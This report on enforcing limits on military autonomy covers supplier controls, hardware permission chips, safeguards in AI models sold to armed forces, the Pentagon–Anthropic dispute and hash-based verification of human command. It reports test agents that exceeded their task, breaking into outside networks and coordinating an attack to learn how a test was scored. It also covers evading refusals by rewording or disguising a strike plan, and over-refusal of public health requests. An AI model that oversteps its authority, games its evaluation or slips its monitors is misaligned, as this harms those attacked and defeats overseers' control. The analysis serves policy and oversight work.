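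Gubrud and Altmann also suggest physical keys. The operator and the commander would each be personally accountable for a key that carried an identifying code, and the weapon would not work without both keys. This would help a state stop a lone operator from using the weapon, much as split codes did for nuclear weapons. But the state issues the keys and can order both people to use them. It could also connect the keys to a computer that approves every request, because a valid code shows only that the sender had access to the key. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove who gave a command, and they propose an early version of Altmann's recorder to provide evidence.

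### Leaving the keys with a supplier

One response is to withhold the signing keys from the state that uses the weapon. If a foreign supplier must approve each change or keep a service running, the state's engineers cannot simply sign a new version. Companies that provide AI models to armed forces through the cloud have some of this power.

Starlink shows that a supplier can enforce a limit on an army at war. According to Lyukov, Ukraine's forces have never been able to use the service on Russian territory. They could not lift that limit themselves, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reported that Ukraine's defence ministry asked for American approval to lift it. Unlike DJI's boundaries, this one has held against a capable user with a strong motive to move it.

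This dependence caused problems for Ukraine in October 2026. On the 14th, Ukrainian advisers said that SpaceX had restricted terminals at the front (Meduza, *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning*, 2026). The restrictions affected Starshield, the military version of the service. Militarnyi reported that drones were losing their connection at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the unit and the type of drone. At least three units reported regular losses at 75 kilometres an hour, close to the limit for ordinary terminals. That would fit a failure or withdrawal of the military exemption, though nobody has confirmed this.

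The next day the threshold rose to about 160 kilometres an hour, still too slow for some of the drones that chase Russia's jet-powered drones. Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions, according to Blann and Morton's *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption* (2026). On 24 October the defence ministry said connections were working again above 400 kilometres an hour. According to Krasnolutska's *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops*, Ukraine had received no explanation from the United States and thought the slowdown looked deliberate.

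Nobody has established who ordered it. The accounts differ as follows:

- Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on 14 October that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield, according to KIOS's *Ukraine says Starlink is back to normal after disruptions* (2026).
- President Zelenskyy said SpaceX had acted on a message from the American government.
- President Trump said he had not ordered the limits. His secretaries of state and defence denied any involvement by the administration, but his vice president hinted at coordination with Musk.
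- Musk later wrote that SpaceX had "simply enforced our terms" and closed a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes, as reported by Zoria (2026), in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*.
- Lyukov did not rule out a software fault.

Musk's two statements may be about different services. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reports that he accused Ukraine of breaking the commercial service's rules but denied responsibility for the limits on the military service.

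The uncertainty about the cause is as troubling as the outage for anyone who hopes that suppliers will enforce humanitarian limits, because a user who cannot tell whether a company, a government or a bug has disabled its weapons cannot tell what it must do to get them back. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone was protecting civilians. The limits hindered the defence against drones that strike Ukrainian cities, and they came while Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Lyukov suspected a connection but pointed out that Starshield played no part in those attacks. A drone battalion told Militarnyi that its troops had all known this would happen sooner or later.

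### Remote disabling of exported arms

A supplier could go further and build in a command that disables an exported weapon. The supplier could use it if the buyer misused the weapon or an enemy captured it. But buyers dislike the idea. In March 2025, after the United States had suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, European politicians asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters their countries had bought. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the aircraft has no kill switch.

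The United States has slower ways to put pressure on a buyer, because the F-35 depends on American software updates, data about enemy radars and spare parts. Withholding parts is an old method with mixed results. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, then lost access to the manufacturer, but kept some flying for decades by stripping others, smuggling parts and making its own. Withholding parts would not work against cheap autonomous drones that fly only once, because they don't need spares.

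A real off switch acts faster, but the enemy can look for a way to use it. If one command can disable every drone of a type, an enemy with a stolen key or a spy at the supplier could disable them all on the first day of a war. Giving each drone its own key reduces that risk but does not remove it, because the supplier must keep all the keys somewhere. Jamming would also block the supplier's command.

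If a weapon's permission to operate expires automatically, the supplier doesn't need to send a signal to disable it. Suppose each weapon needs a new code every 30 days and the renewal dates are spread evenly. If the supplier stops issuing codes, the weapons keep working for 15 days on average, and all stop within 30. A shorter period gives the supplier tighter control, but the buyer has to trust the supplier to renew more often, and a damaged cable or bombed office can disarm the buyer sooner.

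Suppliers have their own interests, so a government that sells weapons may tolerate a customer's unlawful attacks and then cut the customer off over a trade dispute. The method also cannot restrain the supplier's own forces. The states with the most advanced autonomous weapons tend to build them at home, where the same government commands the army and can pressure the manufacturer.

### Permissions enforced in a chip

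Another reply is to put the limit in hardware, where the weapon's main software cannot change it. The November 2026 paper *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a detailed version called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The state would register each weapon and record the rules of engagement and the mission plan as legal documents. Paragraphs of the plan would have matching rules in code for what the weapon may do and under which conditions. A dedicated chip in the weapon would store the rules needed in flight and block any action that breaks them, even without a radio link.

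For certain kinds of attack, the system could require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer. Each would control part of the electronic permission, and the weapon could act only once it had both parts. Headquarters could also cancel the permission, but the chip would stop the weapon only after the message reached it. Until then, the weapon could continue to the limits in its plan. If a plan gave six hours and headquarters cancelled it an hour after losing contact, the weapon might continue for five more.

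The chip could offer better protection against a captor or a careless unit. It would hold the weapon's credential so that nobody could copy the credential into another device, and allied systems would reject a captured weapon once they had been notified that its credential was cancelled. A hacker who took over the navigation software would still be bound by rules that the software could not change.

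So far the idea exists only on paper. Its worked example is a fictional rescue drone in the mountains, and the paper leaves autonomous weapons to a later publication. The designers still have to write a threat model, which sets out the attackers the system must withstand and what it assumes about them. They acknowledge unsolved dangers, including a dishonest operator of the central control system and a compromised component that forges or suppresses its own records. A supercomputer simulation is under way, but it compares harms from AI agents in general and has no published results yet.

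AULA also leaves the hardest judgements, about distinction and proportionality, to the commander and the legal officer. The chip applies whatever they have approved, and its rules do not cover anything they leave out of the plan. If one of them approves an attack without thinking, the system records the approval but does not prevent it.

Requiring two officers to approve an attack does not restrain a state that can command both, as it can in a national army. A treaty could in theory give one of the approvals to a foreign or international officer, but few governments would let an outsider veto their attacks in wartime, and that officer's office would become an obvious target for the enemy. Under the proposal, states would run or accredit the register, and a ministry that wanted an unrestricted weapon could leave it off the register and build it without the chip. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts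 that a participant with "means and motive" can operate outside the framework, although the measures make this harder.

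## Safeguards in AI models and agents supplied to armed forces

The developer of a general AI model can restrict how an army uses it without putting a chip in any weapon. The developer can keep the model on servers it controls and let the army send requests over a network. The model is a set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without asking the developer.

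Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are of this kind. They answer written requests with text or computer code. When a model summarises reports or suggests targets, it is decision-support software rather than a weapon. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a database or a program that sends orders, and lets it work through a long task without a new request at each step. If one of the tools can launch a drone, the model and the drone together may meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

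### What a developer can put around a model

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining examples of them. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). But a trained refusal is a tendency rather than a written rule. Some users get past it by rewording a request, and it sometimes blocks people who have good reasons to ask. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

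A classifier is a separate program that reads each request before the model answers and each answer before the user sees it. It estimates how likely the text is to serve a forbidden purpose, and blocks the text or alerts someone if the estimate is too high. Like a second sensor on a weapon, a classifier helps little if the same input misleads both it and the model. This might happen if a user presents a strike plan as a delivery schedule.

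An agent also needs limits on its tools, and the strongest of these are set outside the model. If the agent's account can read maps but has no credential for sending fire orders, the weapon rejects any order from the agent, however the developer trained the model. The developer can also log every request, answer and use of a tool. Logging does not prevent misuse, but people can find it afterwards if they read the logs. Finally, the developer can shut the service down for one user or for everyone.

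Most of these layers depend on who runs the model.

| Layer | While the developer runs the model | Once the customer holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer can strengthen or relax them | They come with the weights, but the customer can train them away |
| Classifiers | They can screen every request and answer | They disappear unless the customer runs its own |
| Limits on an agent's tools | Developer and customer can both set them | The customer alone sets them |
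| Activity logs | The developer can keep a copy | The customer decides whether to keep any |
| Shutdown | The developer can cut off access | The developer cannot recall the copy |

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, has run on the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025 and falls between these columns. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can step in when they detect harmful activity, but Lin found that Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each request a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not stop anything. Anthropic also banned certain military uses, but the ban was "purely contractual", and it had no technical means of enforcing it. So a developer can lose most of its layers of safeguards even if it does not hand the weights to the customer.

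### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so every user of those models falls in the table's right-hand column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that people can remove such models' safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring, and that developers cannot recall them after release.

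Some safeguards can last longer if developers filter dangerous material out of the training data instead of teaching a finished model to refuse questions about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with texts about dangerous biology. Their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, more than ten times as many as models given safeguards after training. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information if someone included it in a request.

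This method suits withholding dangerous facts, but it would do much less to stop an army from using a model to choose targets. The army already has maps, images and lists of enemy equipment, and can supply them with each request. The developer is trying to prevent a use of the model, and there is no single set of texts to leave out that would prevent it.

In May 2026 the Pentagon (the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks. According to DW, one of them is Reflection, a start-up that makes open models.

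### Agents that went beyond their tests

Refusals concern what a model will say, but agents also raise the problem of what a model does while pursuing a goal its users have approved. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) notes that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

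The larger incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills and they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests that, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, people had misconfigured. Human error made those breaches possible, but Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's agents, also went beyond their task.

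These tests involved hacking, where developers want an agent to be aggressive, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for military planning. But they concern limits that an army would rely on, and even a small failure rate matters over a long task. If an agent oversteps its authority in one action out of every 1,000, the chance that it does so at least once in a task of 500 actions is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. If ten such agents work separately, the chance that at least one oversteps is above 99 per cent.

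An instruction not to attack is therefore a weak safeguard for an agent connected to weapons. It is safer to let the agent draft an order but have weapons accept the order only with a credential that only a person holds. Even then, someone has to make sure the agent can't access the credential through another system.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the break-ins made her question whether these companies are fit to help the Pentagon build guardrails, a role their contracts give them. All four developers that signed with the Pentagon in 2025 agreed to forecast the risks of their own products, which she considers a conflict of interest.

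### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed those contracts, each worth up to $200 million, in July 2025 to build military prototypes. That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

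On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, made the demand department policy. His memorandum on AI strategy ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services, so from then on Anthropic was asking for an exception.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

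Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since a company cannot easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

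At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation after the deadline passed. Within hours OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted use for all lawful purposes but negotiated the right to build technical safeguards into the company's systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*.

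Other suppliers followed in May. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists Oracle among the eight and quotes the official wording as "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumes that the others accepted the same terms as OpenAI, though most of those contracts are not public.

The US military did not stop using Claude as soon as it was banned. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran after the ban, including to identify targets. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. Michael added that users of Maven, the military's Palantir-built software for intelligence and operations, had switched months earlier and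 now worked with models from OpenAI and xAI.

### When OpenAI's contract forbids directing a weapon

The day after signing its contract, OpenAI published part of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract's wording contains exceptions to the red line on weapons that OpenAI's summary omits.

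The published passage lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the department from using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If nothing requires human control of a particular weapon, this restriction does not stop the model from directing it. States disagree about whether international humanitarian law requires human judgement in each attack, so much depends on American rules, including the Pentagon's own policies, which it can change.

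OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limit. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on human control mentions no date, although the next sentence, on testing, cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons with its date, 25 January 2023. Another passage in the contract may settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has released the full text.

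The words "independently" and "direct" are also open to interpretation. If an officer approves each target on a list the model wrote, the Pentagon can say the model did not act independently. If the model sets a drone's search area in the evening and the drone attacks the next morning using its own software, it is debatable whether the model directed the drone.

OpenAI changed its surveillance terms within days. An amendment of 2 March rules out intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys, and the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI announced no change to the sentence on weapons. The critics were not satisfied with the surveillance terms either. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) in March that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson,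 a former under secretary of the Army, said he did not believe the contract really excluded the intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but the missing text is a fair reason for doubt regardless of that connection.

Altman's statement of principle is looser than Anthropic's. He asked for "human responsibility for the use of force", whereas Anthropic wanted human oversight of fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder observes that someone can assign responsibility after an attack, while oversight requires a person to be involved beforehand. In July OpenAI published principles that rule out decisions over the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". That phrase covers more uses than the contract's sentence, but OpenAI does not define how much judgement is "appropriate".

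### What cloud-only deployment can show

Besides relying on the wording, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers, and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved. It argues that these measures make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Lin's findings about Claude Gov support that comparison, because Anthropic had little more than a promise from its customer.

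If no copy of OpenAI's model weights has left the cloud, a drone that keeps attacking after it loses its radio link is not running OpenAI's model. Outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI and the Pentagon about where the copies are.

OpenAI claims that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so cloud-only deployment rules them out. This is right for a weapon that must work through jamming, but not for one with a good connection. Russian crews steered attack drones in real time through Starlink's satellites, and a model on a server could use the same kind of link. Cloud-only deployment would not prevent that, so OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, contract and staff.

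The table compares the published sentence on weapons with cloud-only deployment in five cases.

| Use of the model | Does the contract's sentence forbid it? | Does cloud-only deployment prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy on board a drone selects targets | Only where law or policy requires human control | Yes |
| The model selects targets from a server, over a data link | Only where law or policy requires human control | No |
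| The model suggests targets and an officer approves each one | Probably not | No |
| The model sets the search area and target profile for a weapon that attacks with its own software | Unclear | No |
| The model helps to write the weapon's recognition software | Probably not | No |

The last three cases matter most because they fit the way armies already work. A drone doesn't need a language model on board. The Intercept mentions a New York Times report from August 2026 on fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. The large model can do the planning from a data centre. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* cites a Brennan Center report that AI can shorten the time the military takes to identify and strike targets. If a model suggests 100 targets an hour, one officer reviewing them all has 36 seconds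 for each.

OpenAI's classifiers could catch some of this, but they analyze only the text, not how it is used afterwards. Suppose an officer asks the model to rank the vehicles in a district by military value. The request could be worded identically whether the ranking goes into a report, to a commander who studies it for a day, or straight into a program that loads targets into drones.

Company staff working on site may know more. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February allows its engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. The contract also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out completely before releasing the contract to The Intercept. The documents released so far on Google's and xAI's deals contain no such section, but the government has not yet produced those companies' contracts for classified networks.

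Without such access, a supplier may know little about how the military uses its tools. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and he said that he did not know. Anthropic therefore could not tell whether its terms had been breached.

Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake and that having several was now his first aim. That makes sense for a military that fears being cut off or falling behind. But if one company's classifier blocks a request, an officer may be able to send it to another company's model, and the least restrictive supplier would then set the limit for the whole department.

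### A request for fewer refusals

The models' refusals were also negotiable. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts under freedom of information law and received a document describing "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work, with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a contract version with the same number as that document.

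OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not the final version. The reporters had asked only for final contracts, and nothing they received was marked "draft". The version of 27 February has the same heading, but the government blacked out the text below it.

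The evidence shows that the Pentagon wanted the clause, since OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it, but doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed to it. Khlaaf thinks minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". More innocently, the Pentagon could have wanted to avoid pointless refusals like those the public health agency met.

A refusal rate can't distinguish between these aims. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 1,000 requests, and 25 of those refusals are mistakes while the other five concern unlawful attacks. Fixing the mistakes lowers the rate from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. After that, the model can lower it further only by helping with the unlawful attacks. A contract could instead set separate limits for wrongly refused and wrongly answered requests, but then the Pentagon and the developer would have to agree on which requests the model should refuse.

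### Who should set the limits

Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms excluded battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain if not weapons developers. He listed many more restrictions than the two in the court record. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was so, Anthropic's terms would have ruled out little that the department wanted to do at the time, and the dispute was mainly about who could change the rules later.

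The Pentagon does have a strong argument about dependence. Commanders cannot plan around a tool if its maker may later stop it from doing part of the job, as Ukraine's troops found when their satellite links slowed down. Voters can also remove a government, but not a company's board. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A restriction that both sides write down before a war is also less disruptive than an unexplained slowdown during one.

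Some critics of the Pentagon don't want companies to set the limits on military AI either. Khlaaf told The Intercept that targeting and its limits are obligations of the state, and that she finds it worrying that corporations decide them. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, doubts the companies' red lines because the companies had already signed contracts that mention work on "autonomous systems". The Brennan Center for Justice says Congress and the public often cannot see whether military AI follows the laws of war. It also questions whether the Pentagon has enough access to proprietary systems to monitor them itself.

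OpenAI partly agrees. It argues that companies should inform such decisions rather than make them alone, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, including autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in late November OpenAI was still describing its contracts as a ban on directing those weapons, without mentioning the condition about human control.

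### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that a four-page memorandum contained the whole rationale for the measures. The government had originally argued that Anthropic might have secret access to its deployed models, but by August nobody disputed that the company had none.

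The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the other case. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work that the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

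The courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their results. A developer that cannot change a model already in service still trains the next version and can build new refusals into it. The Pentagon could keep the old version, but the field moves so fast that it would soon be outdated.

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. OpenAI also controls safeguards that can block the Pentagon's requests. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's safeguards, unlike Anthropic's, but that agreement might not protect OpenAI if the department later decided that the contract allowed a blocked task. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

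Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October and that the government urged the full court to reject it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

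In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Michael said in November that the department did not use Claude for war or supply chain activities. The ruling does not bar the rest of the government from buying Anthropic's products. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given US public-sector security teams access to Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds security flaws in software, through Amazon's government cloud. Each team must first pass Anthropic's vetting.

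## Proving to other states that a person ordered the attack

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon does not reassure China or Russia, because they cannot read its redacted pages or inspect the software it covers. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely operated ones, its members would need verification, meaning ways to check that the others were complying. Altmann argues that without verification, even an honest state may secretly keep banned weapons for fear that its rivals have kept theirs.

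### Why inspection before use fails

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But Altmann counts around 40 countries that already own armed drones and does not expect them to give up these weapons soon. A treaty would therefore have to distinguish between drones that wait for a person's command and drones that attack alone. The two may have identical cameras, engines and missiles, and differ only in their software.

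A few cases are easy. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator was designed to act alone. But a weapon that has a link may also be able to act without it.

Inspectors would otherwise have to examine the software. Ford objected that states would refuse to hand it over and could replace it after the visit. Inspectors who got access might still not understand it, because machine learning produces programs that even talented engineers cannot decipher, as Mittelsteadt (2021) points out in *AI Verification*.

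Mittelsteadt still thinks a partial inspection could work. States would open only the part of the drone that fires the weapon, which he calls a "verification zone", and keep the rest closed. Inspectors would assume that the closed parts contain AI, and would trace where the firing part gets its instructions. The weapon would pass if the order to fire can come only from a human source, through a short program that the inspectors can read, and fail if a closed part can send the order. Inspectors would also record a hash of the approved code (a short value that changes if anyone alters the software) and compare it with the hash of the code they find on later visits.

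This partly answers the objection about secrecy, though Mittelsteadt accepts that states would probably have to redesign their weapons because the parts of current ones are too interconnected. Inspectors may establish that the order to fire can enter the drone only through its radio receiver, but the drone has no way to distinguish an order sent by a person from one sent by a computer. A state could therefore automate the console on the ground without changing the drone that the inspectors approved.

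The state could also load different software between visits and restore the approved version before the next one. Mittelsteadt suggests a device that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result. He admits this would be somewhat invasive. An army at war is also unlikely to want an extra transmitter on its drones, because the enemy could use the signal to locate them.

### Records that stay with the state

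Altmann's recorder avoids these problems because inspectors use it to check attacks that have already happened. Gubrud and Altmann first proposed it in 2013. With the details that Altmann added later, the scheme works as follows:

1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons with a treaty body, an international organisation that carries out inspections. Each weapon and each control console has a sealed recorder called a "glass box". Unlike a black box, it uses hardware and software that everyone is free to examine, and inspectors check that it works.
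2. During an attack, the console saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records that it fired, and when. The state keeps both records.
3. The glass boxes store a hash of each record, together with the time. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time to the weapon, whose glass box stores a copy.
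4. Inspectors collect the hashes on regular visits, or the treaty body downloads them through a secure channel.
5. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the treaty body asks for the original records of some attacks. It computes their hashes again and compares them with the ones it already holds.

The hashes let the state keep its secrets in the meantime. Mittelsteadt puts the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, through a widely used hash function and gets 64 characters. The same text always gives the same 64 characters, a small change to the text gives very different ones, and nobody can work out the text from them. A spy who stole every hash the treaty body holds would get only what Gubrud and Altmann call "strings of gibberish".

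The delay protects the rest, since an enemy gains little from knowing where a drone was months earlier. But some secrets last longer, and a year-old video still shows how good the drone's camera is. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details to an inquiry. The console would then have to hash each part of the record separately, because a single hash of the whole file would not match if the state left anything out.

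### One attack and one altered record

Suppose a drone attacks a lorry on 12 March. The times and hashes in the table are invented, and the hashes are shortened to eight characters.

| Time | Event | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:09.0 | The operator selects the lorry on the screen | Nothing yet |
| 14:03:21.4 | The operator gives the command to fire | Console: 7c1e90ab, 14:03:21.4 |
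| 14:03:22.1 | The drone fires | Drone: d25f3b08, 14:03:22.1 |
| 14:03:23.0 | The console's hash and time reach the drone | Drone: a copy of 7c1e90ab, 14:03:21.4 |

Inspectors collect these entries in April. In November the treaty body asks for the console's record, hashes the file with the same function and gets 7c1e90ab, which matches the hash in the April entries. The command also came 0.7 seconds before the shot, as it should.

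Suppose the video shows a bus pulling up beside the lorry, and the state cuts those seconds before handing over the file. The treaty body computes the file's hash and gets e84a16d3, which doesn't match the 7c1e90ab it has held since April. It then knows that the file isn't the original, but not what the state removed. A failing disk could cause the same mismatch, so the treaty would need a rule for damaged and missing records. Without one, a state could alter or delete a file and blame disk failure.

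To avoid the mismatch, the state would have to forge the record before the inspectors collected the hash in April, and then alter the entries in two sealed boxes. Collecting hashes more often would leave the state less time to do this.

Comparing the times of the command and the shot can expose a different trick, in which the drone fires on its own and someone presses the button two seconds later to create a record. The command would then carry a later time than the shot. But if each clock may be wrong by half a second, nobody can be sure of the order of two events recorded 0.7 seconds apart.

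The scheme works less well for a weapon that destroys itself when it strikes, because its glass box is destroyed too. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data before the attack to the control station, where a glass box would store both hashes. But then the state would have to deceive only the equipment at the control station, because there would be no separate box on the weapon to check its record against. This affects many weapons, since Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, many of which fly into their targets (Kallenborn, 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*).

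### What a match proves

If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the glass box stored its hash. If the times are also in the right order and the clocks are accurate, a command left the console before the weapon fired. The copy on the drone is evidence that the drone and console were in contact, but it proves only that the link worked just after the shot.

These checks don't prove that the recording is truthful, because a false recording can be hashed too. A state could film an officer's hands on the controls while software gave the command, and the recording would still pass every check. Inspectors can examine the console's cameras and wiring when they visit, but they are not present during the attack.

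A match also does not prove that anyone thought about the decision. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. Comparing hashes cannot show whether the commander met this standard, though the video might help an inquiry to judge it.

Proof that a person ordered an attack does not show that the target was a military one. In February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. According to a Military Times investigation cited in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), a targeting system had probably used old data that still listed the school as a military compound. If people ordered the strike on the system's recommendation, perfect records would have shown that the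 attacker followed a rule requiring human command.

### How many attacks to check

The treaty body could audit a random sample of records rather than all of them. Suppose that 5 per cent of an army's recorded attacks were autonomous, and that the audit always recognises an autonomous attack when it examines one. The chance that 60 randomly chosen attacks include none is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the audit has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A sample of 60 works about as well for 100,000 attacks as for 5,000.

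The result depends much more on how common the violations are and how well the auditors recognise them.

| Recorded attacks that were autonomous | Share of these that an audit recognises | Chance that 60 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% |
| 5% | Half | 78% |
| 1% | All | 45% |
| 1% | Half | 26% |

If only 1 per cent of the attacks were autonomous, the treaty body would need about 300 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, which is still manageable. Poor recognition is harder to make up for, because if a state can stage records that the auditors cannot tell from real ones, they will miss every attack it hides that way, however many they check.

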